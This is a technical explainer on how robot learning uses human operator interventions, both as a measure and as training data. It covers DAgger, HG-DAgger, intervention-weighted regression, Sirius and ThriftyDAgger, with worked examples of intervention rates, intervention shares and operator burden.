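# Human interventions as a measure and a training signal in robot learning, and what this suggests for language-model agents

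## What an intervention records and the two ways it is used

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's behaviour from data instead of programming it by hand. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, to what it does next. Learned policies still make mistakes, so when one runs on real hardware, a human operator often stands by with a joystick, a remote control or a second steering wheel. An intervention begins when the operator takes control, for example because the robot is stuck or heading for a wall, and ends when the operator hands control back.

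Engineers use interventions in two ways. They count them, because a robot that needs less help is, other things being equal, more reliable. They also train on them, because each one marks a place where the policy went wrong and often shows how to recover. Developers of autonomous vehicles already measured progress by the distance a machine travels before a person has to step in. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), an experiment with a small wheeled robot on sidewalks, argued that the records of these interventions could also teach the machine to navigate.

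Training on interventions needs more justification than counting them, because it is not obvious why a robot that has already been shown how to do the task well should need any correction.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task, usually by remote control. The recording pairs each observation with the action the expert took, and a supervised-learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the observation. Engineers build spam filters in the same way, but a spam filter's classification of one message does not affect which message arrives next, whereas a robot's action partly determines its next observation. The robot's errors therefore change the inputs its policy must handle, so a low error rate on recorded examples does not guarantee a low error rate in use.

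*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a 420-gram drone trained to fly through a forest with a single camera. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of the training images show a clear path with trunks off to the side. The learned controller is slightly worse than the pilot, so it eventually heads straight for a tree and gets closer than any pilot did. The training data contains no examples of the hard turn it then needs.

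Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a compact form. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's in the states the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J stands for the expected total cost. Then

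J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake, so the chance of a mistake somewhere is at most about Tε. After that mistake, the robot may be in a situation its data never covered, where it can go wrong at every remaining step, up to T steps in all. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound, T²ε. For a policy that disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 steps, the bound allows one extra unit of cost on a task of 100 steps and 100 units on a task of 1,000. This is a worst case, and the extra cost is smaller on many tasks, but the bound is tight because on some problems the cost does grow this fast.

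### DAgger, and the trouble with labels nobody executes

The remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's actions in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and behavioural cloning on the demonstrations gives a first policy.
2. That policy runs on the robot, and the system records the states it visits.
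3. For each of those states the expert supplies a label, meaning the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier data, the algorithm retrains on the whole collection, and the cycle starts again from the second step. At the end the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

In the general version, the expert also controls the robot part of the time, with a probability that shrinks each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert has control only in the first round, often works best.

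The corresponding bound is J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N, plus a constant. ε_N is the average error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over the states gathered in N rounds. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over behavioural cloning disappears. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly an error surface shaped like a single bowl, and neural networks do not meet this assumption.

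Ross and colleagues taught a linear controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve behavioural cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and it never fell after fifteen.

It is debatable how much of this carries over to more flexible models. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared DAgger with plain demonstrations on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, using a simulated expert that made no errors. DAgger did better with a linear classifier, but both methods reached the expert's level at the same rate with deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's behaviour. That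 fits the theory, since a model with ε close to zero makes few errors that can compound. The paper also describes a constructed case in which DAgger does harm. A simulated object weighs four times as much in one region as in another, and the expert never enters the heavy region, but the learner does by mistake. DAgger then has to fit a single linear policy to both regions and never matches the expert, while behavioural cloning does.

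Still, flexible models have not eliminated the problem. A decade later, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation on robots that handle objects, lists distribution shift and compounding errors among the factors that undermine learned policies outside the laboratory.

DAgger's practical weakness is its third step, in which the robot drives while a person indicates what they would have done. The person's commands are recorded but not carried out. In the forest flights, Ross and colleagues found that pilots often turned the stick too far because moving it had no effect, and reacted late because they could not anticipate the drone's moves. Performance degraded quickly once the learner began to copy these commands. The researchers added a line on the pilot's screen to show roughly where the current command would have sent the drone, and let pilots label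 recordings at a third of normal speed. They also let pilots take control or force a landing to prevent a crash. In the indoor trials, they used these takeovers as a measure, plotting the percentage of scenarios in which the pilot had to intervene, which reached zero after three rounds.

Laskey and colleagues measured the labelling problem directly. Ten students each taught a robot arm to push one block clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more by driving the arm and, separately, 40 by watching half-speed video of the learned policy and marking with a mouse what it should have done. Policies trained on driving alone succeeded about 60% of the time, against 40% for policies that relied on the marked video. Bad labels could explain that gap, but so could the harder situations that the learner's mistakes produced. To test the labels separately, a follow-up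 had five of the participants drive the arm and then try to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between their driven and marked commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. Five people is a small sample, but 0.22 is very low for people trying to reproduce their own commands.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person drive. The operator takes over when they see fit and keeps sole control until they hand it back, and only those stretches enter the training data. An operator who drives only during emergencies supplies far fewer labels than DAgger, which obtains one for every state the robot visits, but the labels are better because the operator feels the effect of each action.

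### What the log contains

Each time a person intervenes to correct a robot by driving it, the log records three things. Later methods differ mainly in which of them they use.

The moment of takeover is the time step at which the operator takes control from the robot. It is evidence about the steps just before it, because the operator thought the robot was doing something wrong or was about to. The moment alone doesn't show what the robot should have done, and it is delayed by the time the operator took to notice the problem and react.

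The operator's next actions are the correction. They show how to recover from a situation that the policy caused, and behavioural cloning lacks such examples. The quality of the example depends on the operator's skill, and sometimes the actions are not an example to learn from. In the sidewalk experiment of Kahn and colleagues, the operator switches the autonomy off, drives the robot back onto the pavement and switches the autonomy on again. The drive back is a reset, and the robot does not learn to imitate it.

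The operator returns control when they judge that the robot can continue. The time from takeover to return is how much of the operator's time the intervention took.

All this assumes a human-gated system, in which the person decides when to take over. In a robot-gated system, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the timing of a takeover reflects the robot's estimate of its own competence, and the number of takeovers depends on how readily it asks.

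### The measures and their units

An intervention rate is the number of interventions per hour, per episode (one attempt at a task) or per metre of travel. The hours can include all elapsed time or only the time when the policy was driving. Some researchers report the inverse, which is the distance or time between interventions. The intervention share is the fraction of time steps during which a person is in control, so it reflects how much of the driving the operator does rather than how often they have to step in.

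Success rates also come in two kinds. The autonomous success rate is the share of tasks the robot completes when no help is available, and the aided success rate is the share it completes when someone may help. The two can differ widely. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which the robot asks for help within a budget, and reports both rates for a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg. The robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with a person available.

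Studies use different units to measure interventions. Kelly and colleagues report collisions and road departures per metre, which measure the trained car's failures rather than interventions. Hoque and colleagues count interventions per episode, but only in successful episodes, because failed ones run to the time limit and would distort the averages. Kahn and colleagues report the average distance before a disengagement, their word for a takeover. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention rate" for an intervention share, the number of steps under human control divided by all robot steps. Its method reduced this share to 14.6%, from 34.3% for the system it builds on.

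None of these headline figures is given in interventions per hour, and converting them takes information that papers often leave out, such as the robot's speed or the length of an episode. The sidewalk data can be converted. Kahn and colleagues collected 1,926 disengagements over 17.4 kilometres and six hours, or 321 an hour and one every nine metres. But several policies drove the robot during data collection, so this rate does not describe any single policy.

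The hour is a useful unit because businesses pay for labour by the hour. *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports the view of Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist at the warehouse-robot maker Nomagic, that automation often stops being economical if a robot needs a person even once an hour. Nomagic had deployed a new learned model for a Swiss online retailer to handle the situations in which its robots most often got stuck and called for help. The company says that interventions caused by the robots fell by roughly half, but it gives no hourly count, so we can't tell how close the robots are to Wulfmeier's threshold.

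The closest figure to an hourly rate comes from a developer's own tests. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) ran a humanoid robot continuously for an hour on a logistics task and reported the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. This was 137.4 seconds for the company's model and 46.1 seconds for π0.5, the general-purpose robot model it used for comparison. These figures equal about 26 and 78 interventions an hour, far more than one. However, the paper defines an intervention broadly, as any event after which the robot needs outside help to continue, including exceeding the time limit for a task. The robot is usually then reset, so these interventions may not include a correction that could be used for training.

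The same tests show how much the choice of unit can matter. Tommoro's model needed a third as many interventions per hour as π0.5, but it also completed 124 tasks an hour, compared with 19 for π0.5. Per completed task, it needed about 0.2 interventions and π0.5 needed about 4.1, a difference of nearly twentyfold. In simulation, the hourly rates were fairly close, at about 92 and 118, but the rates per completed task differed by a factor of six. A slow robot attempts less in an hour and so has fewer chances to fail, which makes its hourly rate look better than it should.

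### One hour, read both ways

In a hypothetical log, a robot runs for one hour at one step per second, or 3,600 steps. An operator takes over six times, for 50 steps each time. The operator therefore controls the robot for 300 steps, and the policy controls it for the remaining 3,300, or 55 minutes.

As a measure of performance, the log gives 6 interventions per clock hour, or about 6.5 per autonomous hour if we count only the 55 minutes the policy was driving. The intervention share is 300 of 3,600 steps, or 8.3%, and the policy drives an average of 550 steps per takeover.

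The log can also be used as training data in two quite different ways. If the robot learns to copy the corrections, as in the work of Kelly and colleagues, the log provides 300 pairs of an observation and an action. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the takeover itself as a reward signal, a number that the robot learns to maximise. It gives −1 to the transition (one step from a state to the next) just before each takeover and 0 to all the others. Applied to this hour, the method marks six transitions as bad.

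The table sets this log beside two others in which the operator behaves differently.

| | Six takeovers of 50 steps | One takeover of 300 steps | Six takeovers of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per clock hour | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Interventions per autonomous hour | 6.5 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Intervention share | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Autonomous steps per takeover | 550 | 3,300 | 400 |
| Pairs to copy | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
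| Transitions marked as bad | 6 | 1 | 6 |

In the second log, the operator works as long as in the first, but the hourly intervention rate is a sixth as high. This can happen just because an operator keeps the controls between two nearby problems instead of handing back and taking over again. In the third log, the rate per clock hour is the same as in the first, although the operator drives for 20 minutes. Reporting only the number of interventions or only the operator's share of the time would miss one of these differences.

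Success rates are harder to determine from a log. Suppose the first log covers 40 episodes of 90 steps each and the six takeovers occur in six different episodes, a rate of 0.15 per episode. The robot succeeds in 32 of the 34 episodes without a takeover, and all six episodes with a takeover also end in success. The aided success rate is then 38 out of 40, or 95%. The autonomous success rate could be anywhere from 80%, if the robot would have failed every time the operator stepped in, to 95%, if none of the takeovers was necessary. The log isn't enough to determine the autonomous rate, because each takeover cut short the attempt that would have shown what the robot could do alone. Measuring it requires running the robot without help.

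The two ways of training on interventions also differ in how they use the 3,300 steps that the policy took by itself. Copying corrections omits those steps, including the ones that led into trouble, so the policy is trained to recover from a bad position but gets no direct indication of which of its own actions put it there. The method of Luo and colleagues keeps every step, including the operator's, and the learning algorithm has to infer from six marks in 3,600 transitions which earlier actions led to a takeover.

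## Copying the operator's corrections

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) to give the operator uninterrupted control. When DAgger shares control between the expert and the learner, a weighted coin toss decides at every time step which of them controls the car, and the expert can experience this as steering lag.

### The human gate

Let x be the full state of the car and its surroundings, and let o be the observation that the policy receives, which contains only part of x. The operator regards some states as acceptable and others as unsafe. The gate g(x) is 0 in acceptable states and 1 in unsafe ones. The action the car carries out is

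π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o),

where π_H(x) is the operator's action and π_N(o) is the action of the learned policy, or "novice". Since g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes and either the operator or the policy has full control. No formula defines which states are acceptable. The operator judges this while watching.

Training follows the same cycle as DAgger, except in how it collects labels. When the car enters an unsafe state, the operator steers it back to a safe one and returns control. The system stores labels only while the operator is driving, when g(x) = 1. After a batch of drives, called an epoch, the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

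The operator is the only safeguard during training, so Kelly and colleagues advise against the method where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

### A risk threshold from the same takeovers

HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to estimate where the finished policy will be unreliable. The novice is an ensemble of neural networks that each propose an action. The networks tend to agree in situations that the training data covers well and to disagree elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues call this disagreement "doubt". They calculate it by taking the variance of each output (steering angle and speed) across the networks, then the square root of the sum of the squared variances.

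The system logs the novice's doubt at every takeover. The risk threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the entries. Later takeovers are more relevant because they come from policies that resemble the finished one, but an average over too few of them would be unreliable. States in which doubt is at or below the threshold form the estimated safe set.

To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues ran the trained policy in simulation from starting points inside and outside this set. They kept all starting positions, headings and speeds within the same limits, so the starts outside were not unrealistically dangerous. The car had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started inside the set, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures when it started outside, about 12 and 20 times as many.

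The threshold misses mistakes that all the networks share, because the measured doubt is zero when the networks agree. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy. They did not use doubt to decide when the policy should give up control, which they left to future work.

### The driving tests

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with one about every 30 metres in a random lane. All the policies started from behavioural cloning on 10,000 expert labels. Kelly and colleagues then ran five more epochs of about 2,000 labels each with HG-DAgger, DAgger or further demonstrations. In the DAgger runs, the expert controlled 85% of steps at first and about 44% by the fifth epoch.

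In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later epochs. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the expert's labels got worse as the expert lost control more often, but did not test this. The comparison gives each method the same number of labels, but not necessarily the same amount of human time, because an HG-DAgger operator also has to watch all the driving between takeovers.

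Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the behavioural-cloning policy had one collision and six departures. The researchers warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of these results. The published rates imply that the DAgger and behavioural-cloning policies each drove about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove as far, having no collisions would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometre.

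### Better policies produce fewer corrections

The final epoch of HG-DAgger produced fewer labels than planned, because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations and the operator seldom needed to take over. As the car becomes more reliable, the learner gets less data, and each label takes more of the operator's time. If the operator controls 20% of steps, collecting 2,000 labels takes 10,000 steps of driving. At 2%, it takes 100,000 steps, and the operator has to watch them all.

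A shortage of recent takeovers also makes the risk threshold depend more on earlier, worse policies, because the threshold averages the last quarter of the entries, however old they are.

The content of the corrections can also change. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the corrections on a simulated assembly task into recoveries, which return the robot to a familiar position, and movements that advance the task. With conventional interventions, operators controlled fewer steps in total as the policy improved, and the ratio of recovery steps to forward steps fell from about 1:3 to 1:10.

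Researchers have several ways to keep collecting training data. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes the winning entry in the online round of a garment-folding contest, concentrated its corrections on the hardest starting positions. This yields more takeovers per hour, but the intervention rate during such sessions overstates how much help the robot needs in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues also add runs that the policy completed without help, which do not count toward their limit on human data.

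Long tasks delay the shortage, because a policy that improves reaches later stages, where operators can correct new failures. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a mobile two-armed robot that learned to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket. Its average progress through the tasks rose from 7% to 51% after one round of corrections and to 80% after a second.

### Keeping the robot's own steps

HG-DAgger discards the steps a robot takes on its own, even though a policy that rarely needs help produces plenty of them. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that this is harmful as well as wasteful. Without those steps in the training data, the retrained policy may behave quite differently from the previous one and make new mistakes that no correction covers.

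Mandlekar and colleagues propose intervention-weighted regression as an alternative. It stores the operator's steps separately from all the others, draws equal numbers from each store during training, and fits the policy to both by behavioural cloning. If there are nine other steps for each operator step, each operator step counts nine times as much as any of the others. The other steps keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour. The extra weight is meant to help the policy with what the researchers call bottlenecks, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine, where small errors ruin the attempt and operators most often take over.

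They tested the method with a simulated robot arm that operators supervised through a web browser and steered by moving a smartphone. The full-demonstration policies were trained on complete demonstrations of the task, with the same number of human-controlled steps as the other policies.

| Success rate | Threading a rod through a ring, one operator | Using a coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
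| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures use the best checkpoint from each training run, so they overstate every method's performance. When Mandlekar and colleagues kept all the steps, including the robot's own, but gave no extra weight to the corrections, success on the threading task was 74.7%, no better than with HG-DAgger. They also trained their full method on the coffee-machine data collected with HG-DAgger, and it reached 85.6%, against 69.6% for HG-DAgger on the same data. The advantage therefore came mostly from how the method used the data.

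Results from real robots differ on whether training on the robot's own steps helps. In *Pixel-UMI*, training on complete corrected runs gave 80% average task progress after two rounds, compared with 70% for training on the operator's segments alone. But in *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that including the autonomous segments made their real robot arm perform worse, so they left them out. They suspect the arm's autonomous control was worse than in simulation.

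The difference may come from how the runs were selected. *Pixel-UMI* kept only runs that ended in success. Hu and colleagues are stricter and use the robot's own steps only from runs it completed without help. The *Pixel-UMI* comparison is also fairly small, with 20 trials per policy on each task.

### Sirius

Even in a successful run, the steps just before a takeover are probably poor examples. Intervention-weighted regression copies them along with the rest of the robot's behaviour. Sirius, the system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present, removes them. It sorts every recorded step into one of four classes:

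- demonstrations, recorded before the robot starts work
- interventions
- pre-interventions, the 15 robot steps before each takeover
- ordinary robot steps.

The 15 steps correspond to about two seconds, the time that Liu and colleagues' operator typically took to react.

Sirius trains by weighted behavioural cloning, which multiplies each step's contribution to the training objective by a weight. For a step of class c,

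w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's actual share of the data and P*(c) is the share the engineers want it to have. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for interventions and zero for pre-interventions. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps get whatever remains.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 steps: 2,000 demonstration steps, 1,000 intervention steps, 500 pre-intervention steps and 6,500 ordinary robot steps. Sirius gives each intervention step a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each ordinary robot step a weight of 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, so one intervention step counts as much as about 11 ordinary robot steps. The table shows each class's influence under the three methods.

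| Class | Share of the data | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 67% | 11% | 20% |
| Interventions | 10% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Pre-interventions | 5% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary robot steps | 65% | 0% | 36% | 30% |

The length of the pre-intervention window is a guess about the operator's reaction time. The policy copies some of the mistakes if the window is too short, and training loses good behaviour if it is too long. Engineers have chosen different values. *Learning to Fold* uses a similar scheme in which the weight falls gradually to zero over the five seconds before a takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) tried windows of 5 and 30 steps when testing an older method that labels the states before a takeover as bad.

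Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with intervention-weighted regression on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report that Sirius improved the autonomous success rate by 8% in simulation and 27% on hardware over the best earlier methods. The hardware result is less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of each chosen policy. In simulation, Sirius performed best when interventions had half the total weight, and worse when the researchers removed the special treatment of any one class.

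Another experiment suggests that runs with few interventions add little to training. By the third round, Liu and colleagues had more than 3,000 runs of the simulated nut-assembly task. They kept only 500, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on all the runs, and training converged about twice as fast.

### Measuring the operator's workload

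The stated goals of Sirius are to maximise the reward that the policy earns when it acts alone and to minimise the expected intervention share. However, the training objective contains only the weighted copying term. It has no penalty for using the operator's time, so the workload falls only if copying improves the policy.

In the experiments, the intervention share fell over the rounds in all four tasks, and it fell more than with intervention-weighted regression. In nut assembly, takeovers became both less frequent and shorter, so the operator was not merging several short interventions into a long one. The robot and operator together succeeded every time, so the aided success rate could not show improvement. Progress was visible only in the operator's workload and in separate tests of the policy alone.

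Each of these experiments had a single operator, whose habits may have influenced the results. *I3L* (2026) took similar measurements with three operators of differing experience, who each taught a robot arm to hang up a mug over three rounds. Their intervention shares fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%. These figures include the earlier rounds, so they understate the improvement in the latest policy. The operator with the highest share still had a higher final figure than the other two had at the start.

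The intervention share also leaves out the time spent watching. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their operator has to monitor the robot constantly, so even a 2% share takes up one person's full attention.

### When the operator is clumsy

HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius all assume that the operator's actions are worth copying. Weighting makes this assumption more important, because a bad correction gets the same extra influence as a good one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of corrections and found that they are often poor.

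An extended version of *Robot Learning on the Job* shows how much a policy's success depends on the operator. Twelve university students, only four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, each gave 50 demonstrations of the simulated nut-assembly task and supervised 150 further runs. The researchers trained a separate policy on each student's data, and the best policy succeeded 72.7% of the time and the worst 44.8%. These policies learned from both demonstrations and corrections, so corrections alone do not account for the gap. Policies trained only on the demonstrations succeeded between 14.0% and 42.9% of the time.

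A policy trained on a sample of runs from all twelve student operators did worse than one trained on the same number of runs from the best third of them, though no worse than one trained on the same number from the weakest third. For a company choosing operators, this favours a few skilled people over a large and varied group.

Smith and colleagues found that poor corrections can make a robot perform worse than before. They recruited 14 people with little or no experience with robot arms to supervise a real arm, either stowing a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds into a bag. When they trained the almond-scooping policy with HG-DAgger on the novices' corrections, its success rate dropped to 0% in both rounds. Corrections from two of the researchers gave a success rate of 15% on the same task after five rounds, and 40% on the cupboard task.

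Inexperience may not be the whole explanation. The researchers used a virtual-reality controller, while the novices used a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes and twists. The researchers also supplied more rounds of data. Even with trained operators, HG-DAgger did poorly on this task, succeeding in only three of 20 attempts (15%).

Some bad data comes from the handover. With a many-jointed robot hand, the operator's fingers may be in a different position from the robot's when the operator takes over, and the robot's hand then jerks to match them. Liu (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, identifies this as a source of contaminated corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which applies HG-DAgger across a fleet of robots, trains only on short sequences in which the operator supplied every action. It also filters the data to reduce the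 influence of hesitation and abrupt movements around the takeover.

Smith and colleagues developed BlenDAgger to try to improve the corrections as the operator makes them. During an intervention, the robot carries out a weighted average of the operator's action and the policy's, and learns from that average. The operator gets more control when they push harder, when they disagree with the policy or when the policy is uncertain. When the researchers operated the robot, BlenDAgger raised the success rate to 50% on the almond task and 70% on the cupboard task. When the novices did, it improved the policy in both rounds of both tasks, but by less.

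An inefficient correction can still teach the robot something useful. Hu and colleagues tell operators to begin each intervention by moving the robot back to a familiar position, even if this undoes some progress, and then to complete the current step. An expert who wanted to finish quickly would often skip moving back. But going back is usually easier to learn than rescuing a bad attempt, and it lets the robot try again. If a policy completes a step half the time and each attempt is independent, it will succeed within three attempts seven times out of eight.

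On a shirt-hanging task, a policy trained this way on five hours of data succeeded 78.3% of the time. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. The method also did better than HG-DAgger-style corrections.

Hu and colleagues' second rule is to end the run as soon as the intervention is over. Otherwise, the robot would practise the later steps from positions it might not have reached without the operator's help. In simulation, this rule improved learning even without the instruction to go back first. It also limits each run to one intervention, so the number of interventions per episode cannot be compared with that of a system that lets the robot carry on.

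## Letting the robot ask for help within a budget

HG-DAgger and Sirius require a person to watch the robot constantly, so each added robot demands more human time. If ten robots each need a person to take control for 2% of their steps, controlling them takes a fifth of one person's time, but watching them could occupy ten people. One person can try to watch several robots at once, but may miss a failure on one screen while looking at another. Robot-gated methods let the operator do other work until a robot requests help.

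The robot then has to predict its own mistakes. If its predictions are poor, it interrupts people unnecessarily or fails without calling anyone.

### Early rules for asking

Zhang and Cho (2016) proposed SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* because DAgger's constant labelling exhausts a human driver. A second network predicts whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If so, the expert drives, and only those states need labels.

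*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a check on the kind of doubt that HG-DAgger records at takeovers. The policy may act only if the policy's action is close to the expert's and the networks in an ensemble roughly agree. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), however, the expert provides an action at every time step, so they get no break.

SafeDAgger tends to switch control back and forth because it uses the same imperfect prediction to decide both when the operator takes over and when they hand back control. In *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the operator takes over when the predicted disagreement rises above one threshold, and hands back control only when the actual disagreement falls below a lower one. The system can measure the actual disagreement because the operator is already supplying actions. In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger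 switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger.

In both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot asks for help when it is likely to act differently from the operator. But a difference that is harmless while an arm moves through empty space can ruin the attempt when the gripper is closing on an object.

### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger to work within a budget. With it, the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, or when the situation is familiar but the robot is likely to fail.

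The measure of novelty resembles the doubt metric in HG-DAgger. The system trains five policy networks on different random samples of the operator's data, and Novelty(s) is the variance of the networks' actions in state s, averaged over the components of the action.

To measure risk, it trains another network, Q. Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy, with a slight discount for goals that are further away. Then

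Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

The training target for Q is 1 in a goal state. In any other state, it is 0.9999 times the network's estimate for the next state, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal. Setting these targets requires a way to detect that the task is complete. The training data includes runs by the robot alone, because Q has to predict what the robot will achieve without help.

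Let π_r(s) be the robot's action and π_h(s) the operator's. While the robot is driving, it asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, π_r(s)) > β_h.

While the operator is driving, the robot takes back control if

‖π_r(s) − π_h(s)‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, π_r(s)) < β_r.

The robot asks for help if either reason applies, but the operator hands back control only when both conditions hold. Close agreement with the operator suggests that the robot is in a familiar situation, where the risk estimate is more trustworthy. The risk threshold for handing back control, β_r, is lower than the threshold for asking for help, β_h, which leads to fewer and longer interventions, as in LazyDAgger.

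Engineers choose a budget α_h, the fraction of time steps at which they are willing to receive a request. The system computes the four thresholds and updates them as new data arrives. It sets δ_h and β_h at the (1 − α_h) quantiles of novelty and risk over the states the robot has visited. With a budget of 1% and 5,000 visited states, 50 states lie above each of these two thresholds. δ_r is the average disagreement between robot and operator in the states the operator visited, and β_r is the median risk.

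Each reason for asking has its own 1% threshold, so the total can exceed the budget. In the main experiment, Hoque and colleagues measured switching rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

### The cost of an intervention

The budget limits the number of requests because each one interrupts somebody. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden per episode as

B = C(L + I).

C is the expected number of interventions in an episode, and I is the expected number of actions the operator takes in each one. L is the number of time steps lost in switching to the robot and back.

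Suppose an operator performs 20 actions, and each intervention adds L steps of switching time. Ten interventions of two actions each take 10L + 20 steps, while two interventions of ten actions each take 2L + 20. If L is ten, the burden is 120 steps with ten interventions and 40 with two. If L is very large, the burden depends almost entirely on the number of interventions, which is the case ThriftyDAgger suits best.

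The formula omits the time an operator spends watching without acting. That is reasonable for a robot-gated system but flatters a human-gated one.

### What the budget bought

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to thread a ring over a peg. Every method started with the same 30 demonstrations, except behavioural cloning, which got 45. Each interactive method then had 10,000 steps of training with a person available. The table covers all training episodes, but the intervention shares exclude the initial demonstrations.

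| Method | Interventions in training | Intervention share in training | Autonomous successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 15% | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 10% | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 17% | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 42% | 73 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 26% | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 9% | 49 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with about a third fewer interventions than HG-DAgger, but its interventions were much longer, averaging 49 actions instead of 14. In successful training episodes, the operator took an average of 43.6 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 20.3 with HG-DAgger. With a nominal budget of 1%, the operator controlled the robot 42% of the time, because the budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long each intervention lasts. The robot takes back control only when its estimated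 risk is below the median, which is a demanding condition.

Under the burden formula, the operator's burden during training was 84L + 4,153 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 124L + 1,705 steps with HG-DAgger, where L is the burden of one interruption, measured in steps. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if L is more than about 61. If we also count watching, the HG-DAgger operator was occupied for all 10,000 steps, and ThriftyDAgger took less of the operator's time as long as L was less than about 70.

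Hoque and colleagues take the result of 73 against 57 as evidence that the robot's requests were as informative as interventions chosen by an expert. However, the ThriftyDAgger policy trained on 6,840 human actions, including the initial demonstrations, against 4,392 for HG-DAgger, so the amount of help may explain the difference as much as its timing does. On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions but succeeded 52 times out of 100, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger.

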